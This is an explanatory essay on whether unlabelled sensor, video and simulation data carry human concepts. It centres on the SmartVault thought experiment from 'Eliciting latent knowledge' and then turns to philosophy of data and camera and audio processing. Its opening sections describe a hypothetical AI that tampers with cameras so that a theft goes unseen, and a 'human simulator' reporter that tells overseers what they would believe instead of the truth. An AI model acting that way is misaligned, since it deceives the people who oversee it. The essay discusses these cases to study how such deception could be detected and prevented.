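# Human choices in supposedly raw sensor, video and simulation data

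## Predictors, ontologies and the appeal to raw observations

Many machine-learning systems learn by predicting recordings of the world, such as the next frames of a video or the next readings of a sensor. People often call these recordings raw when nobody has labelled or described them. Some arguments in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, concern a hypothetical, very capable system that has learned from raw recordings alone. Its internal concepts might resemble none of ours, so people might be unable to understand or question it. One objection is that the recordings are less raw than they look, because people designed the sensors, aimed the cameras, selected the footage and chose the simulators' variables.

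### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a building called the SmartVault. It guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators, the devices that act on the room. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

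The core of that system is a predictor, a model trained to predict future or missing observations. This predictor takes the camera's stream so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted video scores well.

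The score depends only on the video, so it can be misleading. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The owner could add cameras, even cameras that watch each other, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, where a plan fools every sensor.

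They turned to the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, its computation must somehow take account of the tampering. The model therefore contains information about the theft that doesn't appear in the video. To extract it, they proposed adding a reporter, a component trained to answer human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening, then branches off to produce answers.

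The knowledge in question is latent, meaning hidden from the person who asks, and adding cameras does not always reveal it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams data from its camera and laser range-finder to a human operator. The operator receives exactly the same measurements as the drone but cannot interpret the cloud of laser points, whereas the drone's software can use it to infer the size and shape of nearby objects.

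### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

People can give correct answers only about scenes they understand. The obvious way to train a reporter is therefore to have people watch videos of a weak AI operating the vault, whose attempts at tampering are easy to see, and answer questions about them. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer these easy questions will keep answering honestly when the plans become too sophisticated for people to follow.

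Christiano and colleagues tested this hope on paper by assuming, as a simplification, that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, with arrows from each node to those that depend on it. Given the values of the observed nodes, the net yields probabilities for all the others. The human's net has nodes for things like the diamond and the robber, while the predictor's has whatever nodes helped it to predict video.

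Two quite different reporters now fit the training answers:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's nodes, converts their values into values for the human's nodes, and answers from those.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person who watched that video would believe.

In the training scenes nobody is fooled, so what a person would believe matches what happened, and the reporters agree on every question. When a plan deceives the viewer, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, and both reporters have the same loss on the training scenes. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

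Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. In their running example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The report has no entry for sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. Correct feedback rewards honest answers under certain conditions, but it also rewards an agent that gives whatever answers the evaluators would mark as true. The theorem does not establish how often training would go wrong in practice.

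### Translating between two ontologies

How hard the direct translator's task is depends on how much the two nets differ. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's ontology does not correspond in a simple way to the human one.

Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with the diamond's location. The human's net has a single node for it, with possible values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such node. It may instead have one node for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value states what is at that position. Suppose that a thief has put a screen in front of the camera and walked off with the diamond. The direct translator would then proceed as follows:

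1. It takes the values that the predictor has inferred for all the position nodes at the moment in question.
2. It goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, at coordinates some way down the road.
3. It checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and finds that they lie within the thief's bag.
4. It sets the human's node to "Inside a robber's pack" and answers "No" to the question whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

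The human simulator starts from the predicted video, in which a diamond sits on the pedestal. It sets the same human node to "Inside the SmartVault" and answers "Yes" without using the position nodes.

The translation is short because the example gives the predictor a value that means "diamond". If the position nodes recorded only atoms, the translator would first have to identify a diamond from an arrangement of carbon atoms. A robber's pack is also not a fixed region of space, so the translator has to find the pack among the position values before it can tell what the pack contains. Each further layer between the two ontologies, from solid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields, can make the translating function more complicated, but the human simulator's complexity depends on the human's net and stays the same however strange the predictor becomes. A mismatch would therefore matter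 to the vault's owner, because a training process that favours simple components may favour the human simulator more strongly as the ontologies become more different.

It is also not obvious that a translating function always exists. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say precisely what such functions should do or why to expect them to exist. Their intuition was that both nets predict well because they correspond to the same reality, so a translator could go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses mismatches about basic physics mainly as a mental picture and treats messier mismatches as the more likely problem. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay on a disagreement with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a more extreme possibility. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that human concepts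 have no faithful translation into the system's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system.

### Learning without labels

A predictor of this kind is trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. Training hides part of a recording, and the model predicts the hidden part, which serves as the correct answer. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) noted in *Position* that this can be done on a large scale with both text, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and video, by predicting the next frame.

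For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues wrote out a loss of this type. Call the footage up to some moment *before*, the vault's actions *action*, and the footage that follows *after*. Let *z* be a list of numbers that summarises the situation inside the model. Then

loss = KL[ p(z | before, action), p(z | before, action, after) ] − log p(after | z)

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL term penalises the model when the distribution it predicted differs from the one it infers after receiving the later footage. The other term penalises it for giving a low probability to the footage the camera recorded. Neither term refers to a diamond or a thief. The reporter has a separate loss, in which a person asks a question and grades the answer. Going by these losses, human concepts seem to enter only when people start training the reporter, after the predictor has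 already learned its own way of representing the room.

The list *z* is an example of a representation, the pattern of internal activations by which a model encodes an input. Researchers can study the representations of working video predictors such as the V-JEPA models, which learn by filling in masked regions of natural video. These models predict the representation of the missing region rather than its individual pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that they distinguish physically possible scenes from impossible ones better than chance, even after training on a single week of unique video. The paper presents this as a sign that they have acquired notions such as object permanence, the fact that a thing continues to exist while out of sight.

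Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for that notion in the later V-JEPA 2, using an experiment similar to the SmartVault. They rendered pairs of scenes in which a ball passes out of view. The two scenes in a pair differ only within the hidden region, where the ball is either still present or gone. They then checked which scene the model's prediction for that region resembled more. For a moving ball, one version of the model made predictions closer to "present" in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared, and in none of them about a quarter of a second later. When a box closed over the ball, a readout could recover the box's contents from the encoder, the part of the network that turns visible video into representations, for the next three and a half seconds. The same readout found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second.

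These were simple rendered scenes, and a model forgetting a ball is not evidence that it has an alien ontology. The result does temper the earlier claim about object permanence, because Xie and Alanwar found that scores on a standard physics benchmark did not track what their models retained about the ball. They could read the representations because they had rendered both scenes themselves and knew where the ball was, but the SmartVault's owner has no such ground truth.

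Representations can also group things differently from how people do. Google DeepMind (2025) described a vision model whose internal map looked like an unstructured jumble. After researchers retrained the model to match human knowledge of which things are alike, animals and food separated into distinct regions. The earlier map was judged by human categories, so it may have had some other order.

### Text, pixels and the source of concepts

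If a predictor's ontology comes from training, the contents of the training data matter. Language models learn from text written by people, whose words already divide the world into diamonds, vaults and thieves. Tracking the same divisions should help a model predict that text. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* says the most shocking result of next-token prediction is that the models reflect a deeply human-like understanding of a world they have never observed as people do. A model trained on human text might therefore inherit human concepts, though the inheritance may be incomplete. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the structure there, but found quite a lot of it unrecognisable.

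Video appears to give a model no human concepts to inherit, because each frame is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and none of them means "diamond". Researchers are drawn to video partly because it holds more than words do. Yang and colleagues stressed that it captures information about the physical world that language expresses poorly. Researchers at Meta and New York University, whose work The Decoder reported, described text as a lossy compression of reality. A model that learns from video would seem free to divide up the world in its own way.

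A predictor trained on pixels might still arrive at human concepts by another route. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learners converge on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that some researchers argue language models and vision models may be converging on a single way of representing the world as they grow more powerful. If so, the predictor could have something close to our concept of a diamond without having taken it from us.

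The predictor in the SmartVault scenario can understand human language. Christiano and colleagues gave modelling "videos from the real world" as one example of a training task, but they counted a wrong answer as a clear failure only if the AI understands how people use the relevant words. A predictor whose concepts don't come from people would require a stricter scenario, in which the model learns from observations alone.

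### The reply

The reply is that nobody could carry out this stricter scenario, because a camera records only part of the world and people choose which part. Somebody designed the sensor, decided where to mount it and when to switch it on, and kept only some of the footage. For a simulated world, somebody chose which quantities to simulate. The SmartVault's own camera points at a pedestal because a person values what stands there. Such decisions follow what people notice, want and have names for. The resulting data are therefore human-shaped, meaning that their content depends statistically on human concepts or purposes, even if nobody has labelled any of the frames. A model that learns to predict such data well will pick up those concepts, so its ontology will be less foreign than the thought experiment supposes.

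This reply runs together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

Every dataset exists because someone decided to record, keep or generate it. A reader commenting on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post about why different minds might form the same concepts, similarly observes that learners, often humans, naturally generate data sets. This claim is about where data come from, so someone could accept it and still think that the choice had little effect on what the data contain.

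*The choices carry human concepts.* This is a claim both that the choices leave a mark on the data and that the mark has to do with concepts. A buyer who picks a camera by its price has made a choice, but the footage may not reflect any human way of dividing up the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* shows where people may disagree. It treats human-generated data as a layer of environment that a learner can share with us, on top of shared physics. It also says that a fairly universal neural network arrives at the concept of apples even from "raw photographs". If photographs count as human-generated data, that concept may come partly from the people who took them. Otherwise, the example supports the view that it comes from the world.

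*Models absorb those concepts.* This claim is about learning. Footage could depend on human concepts in ways that a predictor never uses, or that it encodes in a form with no simple translation into ours. Even when a model and a person share a concept, the reason is open to dispute. *An Ontology of Representations*, a post on the limits of such convergence, describes a camp that attributes the similarity between models to "just shared data", and objects that this understates how much the temporal structure of the world constrains what they learn. Finding a human concept in a model trained on pixels therefore wouldn't be enough to show that human choices had put it there.

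## What "raw" means and when a choice carries a concept

People who call a recording raw may mean any of four things. They may mean that nobody has labelled it, that nobody has altered it since the instrument produced it, that nobody has picked it out of a larger stock, or that no human purpose affected what it contains. A recording can be raw in one of these senses and not in another:

- Unlabelled footage may be heavily processed. A phone's video of a street comes with no description of the cars in it, but the phone has already adjusted the colours and compressed the file.
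- Unprocessed readings may carry labels. A chemist who melts samples of lead and writes down every thermometer reading has not yet averaged anything, but each number already stands under the heading "lead".
- An unselected set may serve a narrow purpose. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, describe a search at the CERN laboratory that produced about 290,000 photographs of a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. The full set leaves nothing out, but physicists ran the experiment to look for one kind of particle interaction.
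- A recording that no purpose affected may have labels. If a dropped camera switches itself on and films the gravel, nobody's aims determined the picture, though somebody could later tag every frame "gravel".

In the stricter SmartVault scenario, a predictor gets its concepts from observation alone, so the recordings must be free of human purposes, or at least of human concepts. But self-supervised learning guarantees only that the recordings have no labels.

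### The case that people make data

"Data" is Latin for "things given", but Leonelli (2015) argued in *What Counts as Scientific Data?* that data are "clearly made". For example, ethologists' photographs of a bison herd depend on the type of camera, where the observer stands and what interests her.

In the introduction to *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, Gitelman and Jackson located the human contribution even earlier, arguing that nothing is data until somebody imagines it as data, and that each discipline has its own norms for doing so. They compared the supposed rawness of data with the supposed objectivity of photographs. A photographer has to stand somewhere, point the camera and shoot, but early viewers thought that light drew the picture without an artist, an idea that Henry Fox Talbot put into the title of his book *The Pencil of Nature*. Gitelman and Jackson thought it unlikely that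 anyone would disagree that data are never entirely raw, and they offered their title as a "friendly reminder" more than a thesis. Such a general point is of limited use in the reply to the SmartVault argument, because if every dataset is "cooked", knowing that a particular one is cooked doesn't tell us which concepts, if any, a predictor could pick up from it.

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is "theory-laden", because prior knowledge of a thing shapes how we observe it. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, added in 1962 that what people see depends partly on what their earlier experience has taught them to see. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), which quotes both, says the claim has been vague from the start.

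Both statements are about the viewer. A doctor may see a fracture in an X-ray where a visitor sees grey streaks, but the file holds the same grey values for both. A predictor receives the file, so the doctor's trained eye does not by itself put the concept of a fracture into the predictor's data. Hanson's point matters more when a person's perception is part of the instrument. Bogen and Woodward recall the French physicists who reported a nonexistent radiation, called N-rays, in the early twentieth century. National pride and the recent discovery of other rays had predisposed them to believe in it. Their expectations got into the data because the data were what they believed they had seen.

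Philosophers have since extended the claim to equipment. Boyd and Bogen explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2026) that anyone who uses a thermometer reading relies on theoretical assumptions, and would not be justified in using it if those assumptions were false. They also report that recent scholars ask why this dependence should be a problem. Feser (2025) credits Hanson with making clear that theory-ladenness does not by itself lead to relativism. The theory used to design a thermometer allows its reading to follow the temperature.

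Leonelli defines data by how people use it. An object counts as data if somebody treats it as potential evidence for a claim and if people can pass it around. A colony of genetically engineered mice can be data, and so can photographs of the mice or samples of their blood. The same object can therefore stop being data without changing. If the SmartVault's owner gave up on using an old tape as evidence, the tape would no longer count as data, even though every pixel on it would be the same. So the definition determines whether a recording counts as data but not what it contains, which is what matters to a predictor.

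Leonelli also noted that researchers often produce data without knowing which phenomenon the data document, sometimes just because they have access to an instrument. Someone decided to make such a recording, but may have had no concept in mind more specific than "something interesting".

### What instruments record regardless of their makers

Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena helps separate what people contribute to a recording from what the world contributes. In an experiment to measure the melting point of lead, the data are individual thermometer readings. These differ slightly because each depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer, when someone read it, and many other factors. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. The experimenter estimates this figure from the mean of many readings, none of which need match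 it exactly.

Data in this sense belong to a particular set-up, whereas phenomena have stable features that quite different set-ups can detect. The CERN physicists were looking for weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, and took roughly 100 of their 290,000 photographs as evidence of them. Physicists at an American laboratory worked instead with records of discharge patterns in electronic particle detectors, and in a crucial run they interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence of the same thing. Both teams knew what they were looking for, so their agreement doesn't rule out the influence of expectation. Still, if the neutral currents had come only from the choices behind one apparatus, a very different apparatus should not have shown them.

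Philosophers disagree about how far this protects data from theory. Nardini (2011), in *Saving the Phenomena in Molecular Biology*, explained that in Bogen and Woodward's account, theory-ladenness affects the step from phenomena to theoretical entities but not the step from data to phenomena. Schindler (2011), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, objected that scientists may ignore data that look irrelevant from their theoretical perspective, and that the theory under test can be critical to deciding which data are reliable. His objection is more useful than Hanson's for the question about predictors because it describes how a theory can change the contents of a dataset. A predictor trained on the 100 chosen photographs would receive data that physicists had filtered with neutral currents in mind, while one trained on all 290,000 would also receive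 the tracks of everything else that went through the chamber.

A predictor also differs from a scientist in what it has to explain. Bogen and Woodward held that no single theory could predict an individual thermometer reading, and the experimenter doesn't need one, since averaging removes most of the local detail. A predictor trained on the readings lowers its loss by capturing any regularity in them, including a lag in the thermometer or the habits of the person who reads it, so it will learn a good deal about what people built. But much of that is as physical as the lead in the experiment. The liquid in a bubble chamber and the shielding around it affect every photograph without sorting the world into human categories.

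An instrument's results can also surprise the people who built it. Bogen and Woodward describe a vat of cleaning fluid that physicists buried a mile under the Black Hills to catch neutrinos, particles emitted by reactions in the sun's core. A few neutrinos turned chlorine in the fluid into radioactive argon, which the physicists flushed out and counted. The concept of a neutrino governed the whole design, but the physicists couldn't choose how often the detector would respond. It registered only about a third of the neutrinos that models of the sun had predicted.

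### A test for when a choice carries a concept

"A human chose it" is therefore a weaker claim than "it contains a human concept". People can choose for reasons that have nothing to do with the content of a recording, and a concept can guide the design of an instrument without determining what it records. The following working test for the stronger claim is this reference's own and has no source in the literature. It takes one concept at a time and compares the real recording with a blind one, meaning the recording that would have resulted if chance had settled the same choice. The choice carries the concept if it meets three conditions:

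1. The choice varies with what falls under the concept. If other things had fallen under it, or the same things had been elsewhere, the person would have chosen differently.
2. The choice leaves a trace in the data's distribution, so that some kinds of frame or reading are more or less common than in the blind recording.
3. The choice makes the concept more useful for predicting the data.

Usefulness needs a measure. Take two predictors of the same size, train them on the same recordings, and give one of them an extra input that states what falls under the concept at each moment. Then

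gain = loss without the extra input − loss with it

and the choice meets the last condition if the gain is larger on the real recording than on the blind one. The comparison is there because some concepts help with almost any footage. A predictor that knows where the solid objects are will probably do better even on randomly aimed video. If the world itself favours a concept, as the natural abstraction hypothesis supposes, the concept will already produce a gain on the blind recording, and the test credits people only with the increase. It says nothing about whether a given predictor will in fact learn the concept, only whether the choice has made the concept more worth learning.

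The owner of a diamond points a camera at a pedestal because the diamond stands there, and would point it elsewhere if the diamond were elsewhere. The choice also leaves a clear trace in the footage, since a camera aimed at random inside the building would mostly film walls and floor. Whether the choice makes the concept "diamond" more useful for prediction depends on what happens in the room. If the diamond sits untouched for a year, the best forecast of each frame is a copy of the previous one, and knowing where the diamond is adds almost nothing. If thieves keep trying to steal it, knowing where it is helps to forecast where they will walk and what they will reach for. Footage of the SmartVault, which includes attempted thefts, would therefore pass. It is less clear that the gain comes from the concept "diamond". "Thing that people want" might help a predictor more, and a cruder concept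 such as "whatever is in the middle of the picture" might provide much of the gain.

A rate of 30 frames a second leaves a trace in all the footage, because it fixes how far a moving object travels between frames, and a predictor has to learn this. But the camera runs at the same rate whatever it films, so the choice doesn't vary with what counts as a "diamond" or with almost any other concept for things in a scene. The choice does depend on the concept of a second, since people who divided time differently would have picked another round number. However, the predictor needs only the interval between frames, and knowing that 30 intervals make up a human unit doesn't improve its forecasts. If engineers chose the rate to suit human eyes, the footage is still human-shaped in the broad sense, but it reflects their purpose without passing on a concept.

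Whether leaving a camera on an arbitrary rock carries the concept "rock" depends on what "arbitrary" means. If a hiker puts the camera down without looking and it happens to face a rock, her choice doesn't carry the concept, because she would have put it down the same way if the rock had been a tree stump. If she wanted a rock but didn't care which, her choice does vary with the concept, and the footage contains more rock than a random view would, unless the ground is rocky everywhere. In either case, having the concept of a rock probably helps little in predicting the footage. Most of what changes in the picture is light, shadow and rain, and a predictor could forecast these about as well with a general notion of a solid surface. The gain need not be zero, however, and it is harder to determine whether any real dataset is free of all human concepts than whether this one is free of "rock".

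### A learner with raw input and built-in concepts

The test covers only the data, but people also design the learner. In *Making sense of raw input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) described the Apperception Engine, a system in which the contribution of the data is hard to separate from that of the learner's design. An earlier version of the engine needed input already sorted into discrete categories, such as a statement that a certain light sensor is red. The 2021 version takes what they call raw, unprocessed information. A small neural network sorts pieces of the input into classes, while a search procedure looks for a short set of logical rules that explains how the classes change over time.

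People built several assumptions into this search. Its theories consist of objects, their properties and relations, and rules for how these change. A fact stays true until something incompatible with it becomes true. Evans and colleagues also imposed four "unity conditions", adapted from Immanuel Kant's account of what a mind must do to have coherent experience. Relations must link every object to every other, directly or through a chain. Each property or relation must belong to a constraint, as "on" does when a sensor must be either on or off. Every state must satisfy the constraints and the rules that apply within a single moment. Causal rules must connect each state to the next. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), a paper on the earlier version, reports that performance fell noticeably when any one of these conditions was removed.

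A scoring rule then ranks rival interpretations. Evans and colleagues illustrated it with the sequence *ababab*, writing each *a* as 00 or 01 and each *b* as 10 or 11. The engine receives only the pairs of bits. One theory sorts the four pairs into two alternating classes. It loses 5 points for its size and 1 point for each of the six steps, because two pairs share each class, so it scores −11. A simpler theory puts all four pairs into one class that never changes. It loses only 1 point for its size but 2 points for each step, because four pairs share the class, so it scores −13. The engine therefore selects the theory with two classes. The preference for simple rules and fine distinctions comes from the people who wrote the scoring rule.

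The "raw" inputs differed considerably between the three experiments. In the number puzzles, they were images of handwritten digits that Evans and colleagues had picked because they were ambiguous. A network already trained to recognise the ten digits turned each image into a list of candidates, and the researchers supplied the relation between a whole number and its successor. The search for rules therefore began with human categories, even though the images were raw. In one puzzle, the network rated an image more likely to be a 6 than a 1, but the engine's solution used 1 because that reading fitted a simple rule for the whole sequence.

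In the puzzle game Sokoban, a man pushes blocks around a grid. The engine's input was the player's moves and a series of images, each 20 by 20 black or white pixels. Nobody labelled the man or the blocks. The researchers had made each image as a four-by-four grid of small pictures, then flipped some pixels at random. They told the engine the size of the grid squares and how many types of object there were, and they called the grid boundaries "a substantial piece of information". Given parts of ten games, the engine predicted the rest perfectly in three, and in one of those three it found rules that are correct for every possible Sokoban board.

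The images easily pass the test for the concept "block". The researchers chose the pixels according to where the blocks were, and apart from noise, almost everything predictable in an image follows from the positions of the man and the blocks and from the player's moves. An image can therefore carry many human concepts even though it is only four hundred unlabelled pixels. However, the engine was built to look for persistent objects, so its success doesn't show how much the images contributed. Evans and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks, which lacked the engine's logical rules. One of them learned an approximate map of the board, though it did best on large objects such as the blocks and may have ignored the man. This suggests that the images contributed something, but the network also had help, because it received the image already divided into squares and its design pushed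 it towards discrete categories.

The last experiment no longer gave the engine a grid or the number of classes. Evans and colleagues took simple patterns such as *aabbaabb*, replaced each letter with a short string of bits, sometimes an ambiguous one, and joined the strings without marking the boundaries. The engine tried different string lengths and numbers of letters, and kept the best-scoring interpretation. For this pattern, it recovered the right length and the sequence *ppqqppqq*, which is the original with different letter names. It still assumed that all the strings had the same length and that its one sensor had exactly one property at a time.

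The bits pass the test for the pattern the researchers had in mind, because the researchers chose the bits to follow it and knowing it makes the next bits much easier to predict. The pattern is only "two of one kind, then two of the other", and a lamp that switches every two seconds would produce it without anyone choosing anything. A choice can therefore put a concept into the data even when the concept is not unique to people.

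## What sensors and file formats keep and discard

Researchers drew the Sokoban images by setting every pixel according to where the blocks were. Camera engineers decide which differences in a scene can reach the file, although they don't control what will be in front of the lens. They choose which wavelengths the camera records, how finely it records brightness and colour, and which details it leaves out.

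*ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on recognising objects in sensor data, describes the usual steps from light to picture. Light produces an electrical signal in the sensor, a converter turns the signal into numbers, and an image signal processor turns those numbers into a picture suitable for human viewing. Photographers call a file saved before that last step RAW. Such a file is raw in the sense that nobody has altered the instrument's readings, but several choices have already affected what the instrument could read.

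### From the scene to a full-colour frame

Silicon sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible range, and most colour cameras have a filter that blocks it. Without the filter, infrared light adds to the colour readings and causes what Amateur Photographer calls "unwanted colour shifts". The filter keeps the picture closer to what a person at the scene would see, but it also discards information. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and many green paints do not, so a camera without the filter could distinguish some leaves from painted copies that look the same to us.

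Each element of the sensor registers how much light arrives but not its colour. To get colour from a single sensor, Bryce Bayer, an engineer at Kodak, put a small coloured filter over each element. In the layout that became standard, which comes from his 1976 patent *Color imaging array*, half of the filters are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Bayer's reason was that people see the most detail in green light and the least in blue, so a sensor that recorded all three equally finely would use part of its capacity on detail viewers can't see. His green pattern also captures finer detail horizontally and vertically than diagonally, and he noted that human vision is said to be sharpest in the same directions. He described another layout that matched the eye more closely, with only one-eighth of the elements blue, but it made the red and blue readings harder to separate and store.

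At 1920 by 1080 pixels, such a sensor takes 2,073,600 readings per frame. A full-colour picture needs three values at every pixel, or 6,220,800. The processor estimates the missing two-thirds from nearby pixels, a step that Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Acknowledging A Digital Imaging Pioneer* describes as interpolation. This step is needed because of the filters, not because of human eyesight. Colour detail finer than the mosaic is already lost, and the estimates of it can be wrong. The estimates also give a predictor something extra to learn, because a rule written by an engineer determines two of the three values at each pixel from the neighbouring readings.

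The processor next adjusts the white balance. A sheet of paper reflects far more red light under a household lamp than under a blue sky, yet people see it as white in both. The processor multiplies the red, green and blue readings by separate factors so that the paper looks white in the picture too. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting objects across different sensors, notes that these factors can vary threefold or more; they also correct for exposure and the sensor's own sensitivity. If the file doesn't store them, nobody can tell from the colour of the paper whether a lamp or the sky lit the room. The step imitates human colour vision, though a machine that had to recognise paper in changing light might benefit from a similar correction.

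The brightness curve comes from a shortage of numbers. A 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels, but an ordinary image file has only 256 for each colour. Dividing every reading by 16 would make the values fit, but it would leave two output levels for the darkest 32 sensor levels. Cameras apply a curve instead, roughly

output = 255 × (reading / 4095)^(1/2.2)

which spreads those 32 levels across the lowest 28 or so output levels. Near white, it merges about 35 sensor levels into one. Eyesight is a large part of the reason, since people notice a small difference in a dark area more easily than the same difference in a bright one. Physics points the same way. An element that receives 10,000 photons on average will vary by about 100 from one exposure to the next, while one that receives 100 will vary by about 10. Fine steps in the bright areas would therefore record mostly noise.

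### From the frame to the video file

Finished frames of this size, at 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, add up to

1920 × 1080 × 24 × 30 = 1,492,992,000 bits per second

or about 1.49 gigabits. A streamed video may use 5 megabits a second, about 300 times less.

The first halving comes from 4:2:0 subsampling. The file keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each two-by-two block, so the block needs six numbers instead of twelve. This loses fine colour detail, such as the boundaries between thin red and green threads of equal brightness. The choice of what to discard is also based on human eyesight. Ahumada and Watson, who modelled human vision to choose compression settings, treated its purely chromatic channels as low-pass, meaning that they respond to coarse patterns and miss fine ones.

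| Stage | Bits per pixel | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor mosaic, one 12-bit reading per pixel | 12 | 746 |
| Full-colour frame, three 8-bit values per pixel | 24 | 1,493 |
| After 4:2:0 subsampling | 12 | 746 |
| Streamed video | 0.08 | 5 |

Subsampling brings the total back to what a 12-bit sensor produced. The remaining factor of about 150 comes from lossy compression, which is easiest to follow in JPEG, the standard for still images. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. If a pattern has a strength of 37 and the table's entry is 10, the result is 3.7, which rounds to 4, and the decoder restores a strength of 40. If the entry is 100, the result rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears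 from the picture.

The table therefore determines which details survive. ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the JPEG standard, gives one example table for brightness and one for colour, both "based on psychovisual thresholding", meaning how strong a pattern must be before viewers notice it. CCITT (1992), the telecommunications committee that jointly issued the standard, listed the annex as informative, not binding. The committee behind JPEG also had medical and scientific imaging in mind. The standard requires some table, but the people who write or configure an encoder can choose one that suits a machine rather than a human viewer.

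Video encoders use similar rounding but also save space by predicting each frame from others and storing only the differences. A still wall takes almost no space to store because it doesn't change between frames, and that saving doesn't depend on how people see. So only part of the 300-fold reduction comes from tailoring the data to human vision, and we can't tell how much from the ratio alone.

### How much physics and cost explain

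Someone could object that engineers would have made most of these choices anyway. Bayer wanted a single sensor because it reduces the trouble of aligning several images and makes the camera sturdier. He also noted that some earlier single-sensor designs had been hard to produce economically, and that his sensor's readings could easily be converted to the American television format. Bandwidth is expensive, so video needs compression. Amateur Photographer says sunlight is strongest close to the wavelengths human eyes respond to best. So a designer who knew nothing about eyes might have chosen much the same part of the spectrum.

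These reasons explain why a camera has to discard something, but they often don't determine what it discards. A camera built with the same physics and budget for viewers who, like bees, see ultraviolet light and are nearly blind to red would still have a limited number of sensor elements and a limited bit rate. But its filters would pass other wavelengths, and its compression tables would protect other details. It would still interpolate, and much of its brightness curve would stay the same because photon noise would be the same. The infrared filter, the use of green filters for half the mosaic and the reduced colour resolution of 4:2:0 all depend on the human eye.

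The three-part test from the previous section is whether a choice would vary with a concept, leave a trace in the data and make the concept more useful for predicting that data. "Diamond" fails the first part, because Bayer would have designed the same mosaic of colour filters if diamonds had been blue or had never existed. So do "vault", "thief" and nearly every other category of object. "Looks the same to a person" does better on all three parts. If people confused different pairs of lights, engineers would have chosen different filters, and the video contains fewer of the differences that people can't see. Treating two lights as equal when people can't tell them apart therefore helps in predicting the video, whereas a predictor of full spectra would have to distinguish them.

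Camera processing therefore passes on the limits of human vision more than human categories, and those limits could matter in the SmartVault. A colour camera reduces the spectrum at each point to three numbers, so two materials with different spectra can produce identical pixels. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that would fool a person at the pedestal, the two stones may well look the same on camera too. A predictor would then have to infer the swap from other evidence, such as the thief's movements, because the file would not record the difference between the stones.

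### Sound on a human scale

Audio systems often apply a similar reduction before a model receives input. Simon Fraser University's *MEL*, an entry in an acoustics handbook, defines the mel as a unit of pitch that Stevens, Volkmann and Newman proposed in 1937. Listeners judged which pitches were equally far apart, and the scale places a tone of 1,000 hertz at 1,000 mels. At higher frequencies, equal steps in perceived pitch require increasingly large steps in hertz. The four octaves from 500 to 8,000 hertz cover only about two octaves in mels.

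According to Farner (2009), in *frequency to mel formula*, a message to other hearing researchers, the original paper has experimental data but no formula. A common later fit is

mels = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + hertz / 700)

A speech system typically cuts a recording into short windows, measures the energy at each frequency, and adds up the energy within bands that are equally wide in mels. With 80 adjoining bands between 0 and 8,000 hertz, the lowest band is about 22 hertz wide and the highest about 270. Tones at 200 and 300 hertz fall in different bands, while tones at 7,800 and 7,900 hertz can share one. A model that receives only the band totals may be unable to distinguish the two higher tones.

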